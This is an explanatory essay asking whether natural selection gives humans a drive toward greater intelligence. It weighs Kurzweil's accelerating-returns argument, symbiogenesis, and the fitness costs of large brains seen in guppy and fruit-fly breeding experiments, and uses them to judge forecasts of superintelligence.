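# Does natural selection give humans a drive toward greater intelligence?

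## What is the claim that evolution drives humans toward greater intelligence?

Over roughly the last three million years, brains in the human line about tripled in size, and people now learn, reason and plan far better than any other animal. Some writers who forecast superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, treat it as the next stage of that rise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, puts biological evolution and technology on one accelerating curve in his "law of accelerating returns". In this view, evolution drove life toward greater intelligence, humans inherited that drive, and machines will carry it further.

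Critics answer that natural selection favours whatever reproduces, so a species becomes cleverer only when cleverness helps its members leave descendants. Nobody inherits an urge to become more intelligent merely because their ancestors became so. If the critics are right, human evolution is a poor basis for predicting what machines will do.

Much of the quarrel comes from the word "drive", which can mean a pressure on a population or an urge in a person.

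### Natural selection, fitness and intelligence

The medium ground finch is one of the few resident birds on Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of less than 40 hectares. It eats mainly small, soft seeds, according to the commentary *Every inch a finch*. In 1976 and 1977 a long drought shifted the vegetation toward plants with large, tough-shelled seeds, which only finches with unusually big, strong beaks could eat. Those birds did better, and their offspring inherited their beaks. Between 1976 and 1978 the average beak deepened by about 2.6 per cent a year, going by the figures in the review *Fluctuating selection*. Then heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, which birds with smaller beaks handled better. Within a few years the average beak had returned to roughly its original size.

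This is natural selection, the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many offspring survive. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respect. These conditions don't determine which way a trait will change, and the finches' beaks changed in one direction and then the other within a decade.

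Natural selection can act on a population without changing it. In the simplest genetic model, a gene comes in two versions, A and a, and every organism carries two copies. If organisms with two copies of A leave the most offspring, those with one of each leave fewer, and those with two copies of a leave the fewest, A spreads until it replaces a. If only the fitness of the mixed organisms is different, so that they leave the most offspring, the population settles at a stable mixture of A and a, even though selection still acts in every generation.

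An organism's fitness is its expected contribution to later generations, not its strength or health as such. Biologists sometimes also count its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. If fitness were simply the number of offspring an organism had, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition. Most philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a fit animal can die without offspring through bad luck. An early version of this view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, held that one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. That proved too simple. A line that leaves two offspring every year has four descendants after two years, while a line that alternates between one and three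 has only three, though the yearly average is the same. For intelligence, the most important part of the definition is "in a given environment", because whether a trait is fit depends on the creature, the place and the time.

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Brain size is only a rough proxy for it (a sperm whale's brain weighs several times as much as a human's). Many programs already beat people at one task, such as chess engines that no grandmaster can defeat, but by this definition they are not superintelligences because they can do nothing else.

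### Why a trait evolved, and what a person wants

There are two good explanations for why people get hungry. The historical one is that animals that sought food when their reserves ran low survived and bred more often than animals that didn't. The other is the person's own motive. She eats because she wants food, not to leave more descendants, which she may never have thought about.

Sexual desire shows the gap even more clearly. It exists because it led to offspring, yet people act on it while using contraception, without being mistaken about what they want. A reader asked the philosopher Marc Lange (2006) whether thinking was an evolutionary "error" because it lets people choose not to have children. Lange rejected the premise. Selection does spread traits that lead to more fertile offspring, but it doesn't follow that a creature has reproduction as its own goal, or that a life without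 children has failed at something. Lange still thought it clear that the capacity to think arose partly because it aided fitness.

What serves people's genes can conflict with what people want. In a text that the Charter for Compassion hosts as *Steven Pinker on the Mind as a System of Organs of Computation*, the psychologist gives threats as an example. A threat of retaliation deters others only if they believe the person would carry it out even when doing so was pointless. Genes for a temper that made such threats believable could spread. In that sense the temper serves the genes' "goal" (the quotation marks are Pinker's), but it does not serve people's own wish to live happily and be treated fairly.

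Even a good explanation of how human intelligence evolved doesn't show whether anyone wants more of it. Eyes evolved because sight was useful, but few people spend much time wanting sharper eyesight. Selection might have given humans a wish to be cleverer, or curiosity, or a taste for winning arguments, or none of these. Only evidence about people's motives can decide that. From here on, "directed drive" means a motive to become more intelligent, not a trend in a population.

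### Four claims that people run together

"Evolution drives humans toward greater intelligence" can mean any of the following:

- Evolution as a whole tends toward intelligence.
- Selection has been raising human intelligence and still does.
- Individual humans have a motive to become more intelligent.
- The human rise can be extended to superintelligence.

Even if evolution as a whole tends toward greater intelligence, that wouldn't tell us how natural selection is acting on one species in one century. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) compared the polygenic scores of 409,629 British people of European ancestry with the number of children each person had. Polygenic scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People whose scores predicted more education tended to have fewer children. The effects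 are small and reverse among older parents, and education is not the same as intelligence. Still, a long-term tendency toward intelligence across life could coexist with selection against it in present-day Britain.

Selection could also have favoured intelligence in humans without favouring it across life as a whole. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people of Europe and the Near East. They estimated that the genetic predictor of today's intelligence-test scores rose by about 0.74 of a standard deviation per ten thousand years, mostly before 2,000 years ago. The team warns that nobody in those societies took such tests and that the trait on which selection acted is unknown. Even if intelligence did rise, ten thousand years in one region and one species would be almost no evidence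 about the other few billion years of life. Single-celled organisms, which have no nervous system, have flourished throughout, and some 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive now.

Comparing the two genetic studies also shows that the second claim contains two separate assertions: that natural selection "has been raising" intelligence, and that it "still does". The first may be true even if the second is false.

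Motives vary independently of both. The finches of Daphne Major evolved deeper beaks without wanting them, and selection could raise intelligence in the same way in a species whose members never thought about it. Conversely, a woman who spends her twenties on a doctorate because she wants to think better may well have fewer children as a result. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain their finding similarly, arguing that skills that raise a person's wage also raise the pay she gives up for every hour she spends on childcare. Selection could therefore weakly favor lower intelligence even in a population full of people striving to be cleverer.

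The claim about superintelligence needs more than all of these together. Someone can accept the whole rise of human intelligence and still think it has stopped for good. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, in Philosophy Now, argues that human intelligence came from an evolutionary discontinuity, the arrival of language, and then hits a ceiling because further gains are "invisible to natural selection". This is a weak argument about machines, since engineers can test for abilities that natural selection would never detect. But it is a good objection to the projection, because intelligence may level off at the human level, and the rise alone can't show whether it will. Getting from humans to superintelligence requires further premises about machines, such as what limits their abilities, what resources improvement takes, and who or what will do the improving.

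Given those premises, the evolved drive may not matter. *The Selfish Machine* reports an argument from Nick Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro and others that self-enhancement helps with a wide variety of goals, so an advanced AI could be expected to pursue it without any history of natural selection. If that is right, superintelligence could arrive even if the first three claims were all false.

### The objection at full strength

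The critics' case requires only that selection responds to reproduction. Intelligence then spreads only where it increases reproduction more than it reduces it. When the two effects balance, selection stops favoring greater intelligence, and a change in circumstances can make selection work against it. Critics can still accept that intelligence is useful and did not evolve by accident.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, concede all of this, although they wrote the paper partly to rescue the evolutionary argument for AI (that engineers can probably build intelligence, since blind evolution produced it). Evolution produced human intelligence, they write, "yet it was not aiming at this outcome". Better information processing tends to use more energy and slow an animal's growth to maturity, and these drawbacks may outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour.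 In very deadly surroundings, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acts on traits that have no bearing on intelligence, such as immune defences that continually evolve against parasites.

This objection is about as strong as any against the belief that evolution has been striving toward minds like ours, but it has less force against the other claims. Selection without a goal can still push a trait steadily in one direction while conditions last, as it did with the finches during the drought, so we need genetic and fossil evidence to tell whether it pushed human intelligence upward. People may also want to be more intelligent for reasons that didn't come from selection, such as school examinations. Shulman and Bostrom instead use evolution's inefficiency to argue that engineers could do better. If a process that wasn't selecting for intelligence,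 and mostly produced other things, still produced it, then engineers who select for it directly could avoid much of the waste. Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation this would save; the factor might be 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

### Two senses of "anthropic"

Critics sometimes complain that forecasts of superintelligence rest on "anthropic" reasoning. They use the word, which comes from the Greek for "human being", to make two different complaints.

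An *observation selection effect* is a bias in evidence that arises because only places that produced observers get observed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it by comparing two possible universes. In one, there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. Every civilisation in either universe will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This makes it risky to infer from our own evolution that evolution tends to produce creatures like us.

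In its loose sense, "anthropic" means generalising from humans. A better name here is *human precedent*, the use of the human case as a model for how intelligence will grow in machines. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared it to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. More recently, *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, so AI developers may not need to understand intelligence either. Both arguments use the precedent only to show that something can be done. Inferring from it that machines will improve at the pace humans did, or will want what humans want, goes much further.

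The two objections need separate answers. Astronomers could in principle answer the one about the observation selection effect by finding intelligent life on many planets. That would do very little to answer the objection to the human precedent, which is that machines may not resemble evolved animals in the respects that matter.

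## Does evolution have a goal?

Near the end of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin predicted that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". He reasoned that natural selection works only for the good of each living thing. But what is good for a living thing changes. The finches of Daphne Major evolved deeper beaks in a drought and shallower ones after heavy rain, and neither change brought them closer to a perfect beak. Many of those who came after Darwin also expected progress but thought natural selection too weak to explain it, so they looked for some other force driving it.

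### The inner force

The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" in 1893, from the Greek for "straight" and "origin". It meant an inborn tendency of living things to evolve in a definite direction. Theodor Eimer, who made the word popular five years later, claimed to have found trends in the colouring of butterflies that selection couldn't have produced, because they did the butterflies no good.

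In Darwin's theory, offspring differ from their parents in many directions, and some of the differences spread. Supporters of orthogenesis thought that offspring varied in only one direction. There would then be no alternatives for selection to act on, and the species would keep changing in that direction whether or not the change helped it. Some supporters thought this could lead a species to extinction.

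This form of orthogenesis doesn't need a goal. By 1910 most of its supporters were looking for a physical cause, and the change it produced didn't have to be progress. In the 1930s and 1940s the microbiologist André Lwoff described a directed *loss* of abilities in microorganisms. Other writers did include a goal. The botanist Carl Nägeli proposed an "inner perfecting principle" in 1884, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later described life as heading toward an "Omega Point", a future culmination of consciousness.

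The French philosopher Henri Bergson is harder to classify. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he wrote of an "explosive force" that "life bears within itself" and that must overcome the resistance of inert matter. An explosion isn't aimed at anything, and Bergson accordingly denied that life was carrying out a plan. He thought it had burst apart in several directions, producing the torpor of plants, the instinct of insects, and intelligence. He gave humans a privileged place among the results, but thought most of life had developed in other directions.

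Biologists gave up these theories once they understood heredity better. Geneticists found that mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, and in enough directions for selection to work on. Biologists no longer needed an inner push to explain a straight trend in the fossils, because a steady environment can favour the same change for a long time. In 1953 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson dismissed orthogenesis as "the mysterious inner force". Bergson's version also explained nothing, and the biologist Julian Huxley compared it to explaining a railway engine by its *élan locomotif*. A small part of the idea survives, since some mutations happen more often than others and this can slightly bias adaptation, but nothing about such a bias points toward intelligence in particular.

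### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil doesn't rely on an inner force. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he starts from feedback, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each stage of evolution produces methods that the next stage uses. DNA, for example, gave life a way to record a design and try out variations on it.
2. Because the methods keep improving, each stage takes less time than the one before, and progress speeds up exponentially.
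3. Over time, the "order" of the information in the process increases.
4. So do the "returns", such as the speed and cost-effectiveness of the process. Success also attracts resources, which speeds up growth again.
5. Any single method eventually runs out, and a new one takes over.
6. Biological evolution produced a species that makes technology, so technology continues the same process.

Kurzweil backs this up with a timetable. The first steps of life took billions of years. In the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, major changes took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web spread in a few years. He expects biological and machine intelligence to combine, and calls the result "the next step in evolution".

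The first step doesn't require a goal. If some organisms happen to develop a better way of copying their genes, it spreads because they leave more descendants. The third step is different, because "order" has to be judged against a standard. In a shorter statement of the law, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation levels adds information but no order. A simple theory that unites several older ones may have more order than they did, although it is less complex. In the evolution of living things, he writes, "the purpose is to survive".

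A tapeworm's distant ancestors had a gut, but the tapeworm has none and absorbs food that its host has already digested. If losing the gut helped it survive, the loss increased its order by this definition, and Kurzweil grants in general terms that a better fit can come from simplification. So order can increase without any increase in intelligence, even while a body becomes simpler. To get from order to intelligence, Kurzweil must also assume that greater intelligence usually helps a creature survive, or at least that it keeps helping in some line of descent. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the feedback in the first step, because it depends on the benefits and drawbacks of brains under particular conditions.

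Kurzweil says that the trend toward order generally produces greater complexity. That doesn't establish a trend toward intelligence, because neither order nor complexity is the same as intelligence. The human immune system, for example, is extremely complex, but it doesn't enable people to plan.

Another problem is that the purpose changes with the environment. Kurzweil compares life to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that simulates evolution to solve a problem such as how to make money on the stock market, and he calls defining the problem the key to the method. A programmer can keep that purpose fixed for as long as the program runs, but nobody did this for the finches. By Kurzweil's measure, their order fell each time the weather changed the seeds they had to eat. To say that order rises exponentially over billions of years, one would need a way to compare fit to one environment with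 fit to another, and Kurzweil gives no unit for it. He even holds that asteroid impacts end up deepening order, which makes it hard to think of an event that would count against the law.

The timetable is easier to check, but it includes only steps that led to people with computers, from cells through animal bodies and humans to tools. The milestones in a modern bacterium's ancestry would be quite different and might not come closer together over time. At most, the timetable shows that change accelerated along one line of descent.

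The law is more believable for technology, where people have goals. Chip designers have wanted faster chips for decades, and they throw away slower designs. But that is a reason to doubt the sixth step. If engineering progresses because engineers have goals, it isn't simply a continuation of the evolution that produced the tapeworm.

### Mergers that compute more

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, makes a more careful case that evolution has a direction. He draws on an experiment with no built-in goal.

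Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 short programs, each a string of 64 random characters. In every round, the computer joined programs in pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split it in two again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. The researchers set no task and gave no scores. Even so, programs that copied themselves appeared and took hold within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of the runs. The team never saw self-copying arise in another programming language, where it is possible but takes a longer program.

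Self-copying programs spread because each copy replaces something that doesn't copy itself. Noema's *The Prospect of 'More Than Human' Intelligence* quotes Agüera y Arcas and his co-author James Manyika, who describe this as stability. Inanimate things degrade over time, but a thing that heals or reproduces itself will still be around later, or its offspring will. This is a minimal form of natural selection, and it plainly has no purpose.

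The next part of the argument concerns symbiogenesis, the origin of a new kind of organism from a partnership of older ones. The mitochondria in human cells, which release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book that appears online, Agüera y Arcas connects such mergers with what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called major evolutionary transitions. In a major transition, things that used to replicate separately come to replicate only as a whole. They divide labour among themselves, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise. In 1995 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight such transitions, including the origin of complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled bodies, insect colonies and human language.

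Agüera y Arcas's argument involves intelligence because he equates it with prediction. A living thing has to model whatever in its surroundings affects its future. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, a summary of a talk on the book, partners in a symbiosis must also model each other, and merging lets them compute in parallel. The merged whole can therefore predict more than its parts could, which helps it survive. It also learns better, which brings the next merger sooner. Agüera y Arcas told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, that life and intelligence are closely coupled because both are computational.

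In *What Is Intelligence?*, a public conversation about the book, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss why this process would run mostly one way. Nobody could make a stone-tipped spear before there were stone points, and complex cells couldn't form before there were simple cells to combine. Each merger adds to the parts that can merge next, so mergers should become more frequent. They are also hard to reverse. Agüera y Arcas allows for collapses and die-offs and speaks of "snakes and ladders", but he thinks the overall pattern is toward larger and more complex wholes.

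*Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (Complexity Digest, 2025), the announcement of a lecture by Agüera y Arcas, claimed that digital life evolves through symbiogenesis instead of random mutation and selection, and that symbiogenesis may be the "creative engine" of biological evolution too. A year later, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, weakened that claim considerably.

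The team built a detector that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. In ordinary runs, where programs met and rewrote each other, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million. But most characters in this programming language do nothing. When the team drew characters so that about half were working instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 programs. Adding one more useful character to that half, which made it easier to copy a program into the right place, reduced the number to 94,000.

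Knierim and colleagues then blocked mergers, which they defined as the copying of characters together that no program had copied together before. Even when they allowed only the simplest mergers, self-copying programs still appeared, though somewhat more slowly and without taking over the whole population. They conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way of finding self-copiers in this system, but they still believe, on other evidence, that biology makes powerful use of recombination. The merger that produced mitochondria is not in doubt, so there is still biological evidence for the role of mergers in the history of life, but this simulation can no longer be used to support it.

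The step to intelligence needs separate support. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), researchers again started from random programs, but gave each niche a polynomial to solve. Programs that solved it interacted more often. Over a million rounds, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve the problems. A program that could solve its problem but not copy itself disappeared, however good its solutions were. Problem-solving evolved here because the experimenters rewarded it with more interactions. Kurzweil's law lacked this premise, that selection rewards problem-solving.

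Even if larger wholes compute more, their members may not. Agüera y Arcas contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who can walk into the forest with nothing and come out three days later with food. A city can do far more than a Pirahã village, but he describes city dwellers as de-skilled and unable to survive alone. Groups could therefore tend to become cleverer even if individual people have no such tendency.

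Agüera y Arcas regards AI as the latest major transition, a new partnership between humans and machines. So far it fits the definition poorly, because people can still have children without AI, so the partners have not become a whole that can only replicate together. When Bratton asked him what counts as the next transition, he answered "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale". AI may well meet that standard, but the standard is too broad, since a large asteroid impact would also meet it.

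### No foresight and no ladder

The basic objection to all of these arguments is that natural selection depends on how well existing variants reproduce now, not on what they might lead to later. A mutation for slightly larger brains will become rarer if it causes more deaths than it prevents, even if a few more mutations of the same kind might have led to farming and antibiotics a hundred thousand years later.

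Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, also objects to the way people picture evolution, as a ladder on which fish become reptiles, reptiles become mammals and mammals become humans, each "a little more evolved" than the last. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, a disc with the earliest life at the centre and today's species around the rim, including humans, cockroaches, clams, ferns and bacteria. All of them come from an unbroken chain of some three billion years of successful reproduction.

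He is right that no living species is more evolved than another in this sense. The idea of an evolutionary ladder is even weaker if we count generations instead of years, because many bacteria can divide several times a day. If evolution led steadily toward intelligence, bacteria would have had far more generations than we have had to develop it.

But species that have been evolving for the same length of time can differ in their abilities. Humans are much better at learning than clams, for example, though clams have been evolving for just as long.

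Kelly also argues that there is no ladder of intelligence. He points out that no scientist can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, but they don't rule out every comparison. If one animal learns and reasons better than another across nearly every kind of task, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent, even if it is worse at remembering where it left acorns. Each ability could also have its own trend.

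The belief that evolution has a direction depends very little on seeing it as a ladder from lower to higher forms of life. Agüera y Arcas believes in a direction but also rejects the ladder. In his account, bacteria didn't become obsolete when complex cells and animals arrived, but gained new places to live, such as the animals' guts.

### Is reproduction the goal instead?

Natural selection does not aim at intelligence or reproduction. Critics who deny that evolution aims at intelligence can slip into saying that it aims at reproduction, which is the same mistake if taken literally.

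Biologists nevertheless find it hard to do without words like "purpose". Colin Pittendrigh, who coined the term *teleonomy* in 1958, recalled that for a while biologists would say only that a turtle "came ashore and laid its eggs", not that it came ashore *to* lay them, in case this implied that a future event had caused the journey. Pittendrigh thought they were being too careful. He offered "teleonomy" as a name for the end-directed behaviour and structure of living things, so that biologists could describe these without that implication.

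The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word and tied it to the idea of a program. He argued that it is correct to say a wood thrush migrates in autumn "in order to" escape the cold and the shortage of food, because natural selection shaped a program in the bird that controls its flight. But Mayr refused to extend this reasoning to evolution itself. A lineage of thrushes has no such program, and he said that research had found "no evidence whatsoever" for goal-seeking in lines of descent.

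The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a similar account of biological function, called the *selected-effect* view. It holds that a trait's function is the effect that helped past organisms survive and reproduce, and so explains why the trait exists today. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but on this view only pumping is its function, because pumping helped the animal's ancestors and the noise did not.

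If human intelligence spread because it helped our ancestors find food and win allies, then those are among its functions. Becoming greater is not, just as growing bigger is not a function of the heart. Knowing what intelligence is for therefore doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect it to increase.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists use this kind of language. Sometimes they treat an organism as an agent whose traits are means to a goal, such as reproduction. At other times they treat selection itself as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among designs.

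Okasha thinks the first habit can be justified and useful if the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same goal. An animal's traits mostly do, because its genes mostly reach the next generation the same way, through its own offspring. One exception is the t haplotype, a stretch of chromosome that some mice carry. In a male with one copy, it disables sperm that lack it, so he often passes it to more than 90 per cent of his offspring instead of the usual half. Males with two copies are sterile. It makes little sense to ask what a mouse with the t haplotype is "trying" to achieve, since one part of its genome is spreading at the expense of the rest.

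The idea of natural selection as an agent, "Mother Nature", is harder to defend. We would expect an agent to get steadily more of what it wanted, such as better-adapted populations, and selection doesn't reliably do this. In a forest, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so tallness spreads. Once every tree is tall, none of them gets much more light than when all were short, but they all have to spend energy growing a tall trunk. No sensible planner would have chosen this outcome, which came about because each tree competed with the ones beside it.

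Goals do influence evolution in one way, through the creatures that have them. The biologist Peter Corning calls this "teleonomic selection". People who kept cattle wanted milk, which made genetic variants that let adults digest it useful. These variants then became common in several herding populations, although no herder was trying to change the human genome. Similarly, animals that keep outwitting each other for food or mates could create a lasting pressure for greater intelligence, even though each animal wants only the food or the mate.

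### Direction without a goal

Evolution could have a direction without having a goal, just as a river flows to the sea because of gravity. The same selection pressure might last for millions of years, as in a contest between predators and prey. Mergers between organisms might accumulate because they are hard to undo. Or life might have started about as simple as living things can be, so that even unbiased change spread mostly toward greater complexity. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, in which most lineages tend to change in the same direction.

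Any of these could have produced a rise in intelligence without making one inevitable. Finding out whether any of them did requires counting how many lineages evolved larger brains or more flexible behaviour, how many stayed as they were, and how many, like the tapeworm, did well by becoming simpler.

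## When does natural selection favour greater intelligence?

A farmer who wants heavier pigs breeds from the heaviest ones she has. How much heavier the next generation turns out depends on how far the chosen parents exceed the rest of the herd, and on how much of that advantage their offspring inherit. Geneticists write this as the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average and the average of the whole population they came from. h², the heritability, is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on predictably, and it ranges from 0 to 1. R, the response, is the change in the population's average after one generation.

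If a population of animals averages 100 points on a test of learning, the heritability of the score is 0.5, and the parents average 102, then S is 2. Their offspring average 0.5 × 2 = 1 point above the old average, or 101. The parents' other point came from things they couldn't pass on, such as good conditions early in life.

In the wild, where nobody picks the parents, S comes from differences in the number of offspring. Suppose half the animals score 105 and half score 95. If the high scorers leave seven offspring for every three that the low scorers leave, the parents average 102 when we count each parent once per offspring. If both groups leave the same number, the parents average 100, S is zero, and the next generation also averages 100, however heritable learning is.

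### How a useful trait stops growing

S can be zero even for a trait as useful as intelligence, as a small model shows. Let x be the amount an animal puts into cognition. Suppose this raises the animal's fitness by 2√x, so that each further unit helps less than the one before, but also lowers it by cx, where c is the fitness lost per unit. The net gain in fitness is 2√x − cx.

| Investment (x) | Benefit | Net gain if c = 0.5 | Net gain if c = 1 |
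|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 1.5 | −3 |

Extra investment adds benefit at a rate of 1/√x and harm at a rate of c. The net gain peaks where the two rates are equal, at x = 1/c². If c rises from 0.5 to 1, the best level of investment falls from 4 to 1.

Once a population is at its optimum, animals slightly more or less intelligent than average leave fewer offspring, and S is close to zero. Intelligence is still useful at that point. An animal with x = 4 and c = 0.5 gets a benefit of 4 from its brain and would do much worse without it, but more intelligence would bring no further net benefit.

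The model is only illustrative. Nobody has measured these curves for a real animal, and the model uses a square root because it is a simple way to represent diminishing returns. If each further unit brought a larger benefit than the last, there might be no optimum, and selection could keep favouring increases until some other limit stopped them.

### What the price consists of

Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain takes as much as 20 to 25 per cent of the energy available to the body, according to *Why are we intelligent?*, Rae's review in a student journal of theories about large brains in primates, birds and whales.

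The biologist Anna Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, separates the drawbacks of having a cognitive skill from those of using it. To have the skill, an animal must build and maintain nerve tissue, and when it uses the skill, its neurons use energy to fire. But she thinks some of the most important drawbacks aren't physiological. An animal isn't gathering food while it gathers information, and it makes mistakes until it has learned.

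Some solitary bees in the south-western United States visit a single species of cactus. They hatch with a fixed program for recognising and handling its flowers, and they waste almost no time on anything else. Bumble bees can learn to get food from nearly any flower, and even from tunnels and mazes built by scientists, but a young bumble bee may spend quite a while learning what a flower is. As long as the cactus flowers every year, the cactus bee's fixed program works better than the bumble bee's ability to learn.

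Slow growth is another disadvantage, and it matters more when life is more dangerous. An animal might need two extra years to grow and train a better brain before it can breed. If it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the better brain must raise its later output of offspring by more than half to make up for the risk of dying before it breeds. If its yearly chance is 30 per cent, its chance of surviving both years is only 0.09, and the brain must raise its output about elevenfold.

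### Breeding guppies for bigger brains

Biologists have used selective breeding to test whether these drawbacks are real. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for brains that were large or small relative to their bodies. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then dissected the parents and chose which offspring to keep. They did this in three separate stocks, each starting from 75 pairs. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size.

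Larger brains left the fish with smaller guts and fewer offspring. The team also tested whether larger brains helped the fish learn. They hung cards with two symbols at one end of a female's tank and cards with four at the other, and put food beside only one of the numbers. Later they showed her the cards without food and watched which way she swam first. Large-brained females had learned the rule better.

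Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that this showed better learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained ones might have been hungrier or just liked the sight of four symbols. Kotrschal's team replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that the fish got no other food and all ate daily, that the two kinds of female were about equally willing to feed, and that untrained fish from the same lines had no clear preference for either number. These replies deal well with hunger and inborn taste, but less well with the critics' suggestion that large-brained fish might pay more attention to visual signs, because the team answered it by citing the proportions of brain regions instead of testing it.

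Telling two from four is a narrow skill, and the later results are mixed. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014) that large-brained males learned their way through a maze to a female faster. By the fifth generation, the lines already differed by about 15 per cent in relative brain size and 12 per cent in the number of neurons. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) reports that brain size made no difference to how 96 females from the seventh generation went about learning when the rewarded choice kept switching.

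Selection acts on learning ability only if it affects survival or breeding. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) measured survival in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They stocked six artificial streams with 800 guppies each, half of them large-brained, and after some weeks added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies. Thirteen weeks later, about 50 per cent of the large-brained females had survived, against 44 per cent of the small-brained ones. There was no real difference among males, at 38 and 40 per cent. The team suspects that large-brained males lost their advantage because they are also more colourful, and so easier for a predator to see.

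Conditions in the streams favoured big brains in one way, because the researchers fed the fish almost as much as they could eat. A fish with a small gut and a brain that uses a lot of energy would presumably do worse when food was scarce. The experiment also measured only survival, and the large-brained lines had already been found to produce fewer young.

Without predators, the large-brained guppies did worse than the small-brained ones. For *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies in individual tanks with plenty of food until they died. The small-brained fish lived for 1,274 days on average, 22 per cent longer than the large-brained fish, which averaged 1,044. Small-brained fish also grew faster when young, and earlier work on the same breeding lines had found that large-brained fish have weaker innate immunity.

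Whether a bigger brain helps a guppy therefore depends on what is likely to kill it. More than half the fish in the streams died within those thirteen weeks, and faster ageing doesn't harm a fish that a cichlid eats before it can grow old. Where predators are scarce, guppies are more likely to live long enough for ageing to matter, and being good at escaping helps them less.

It is less clear how far this applies to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose that large brains evolve at the expense of the gut, said she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice, because the trade-offs of a larger brain may differ between species.

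### Breeding flies that learn

Brain size is only a proxy for intelligence, but Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning itself. They offered flies orange and pineapple jellies to lay eggs on, one of them made bitter with quinine. Some hours later they offered both again without the quinine. Flies that remembered avoided the fruit that had been bitter, and the researchers raised the next generation from eggs laid on the other fruit. They switched which fruit was bitter between generations, so that an inborn preference for one fruit would bring no lasting advantage. Within a few dozen generations, the selected flies learned clearly better than unselected ones.

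*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reported that fewer larvae from the selected lines survived than larvae from unselected lines when each had to compete for scarce food with larvae of a standard strain. Merely having the ability lowered survival, since the effect appeared long before the flies had to choose between jellies. A year later, the two researchers found that using the ability was harmful too, since flies from the selected lines laid fewer eggs when they had to keep learning.

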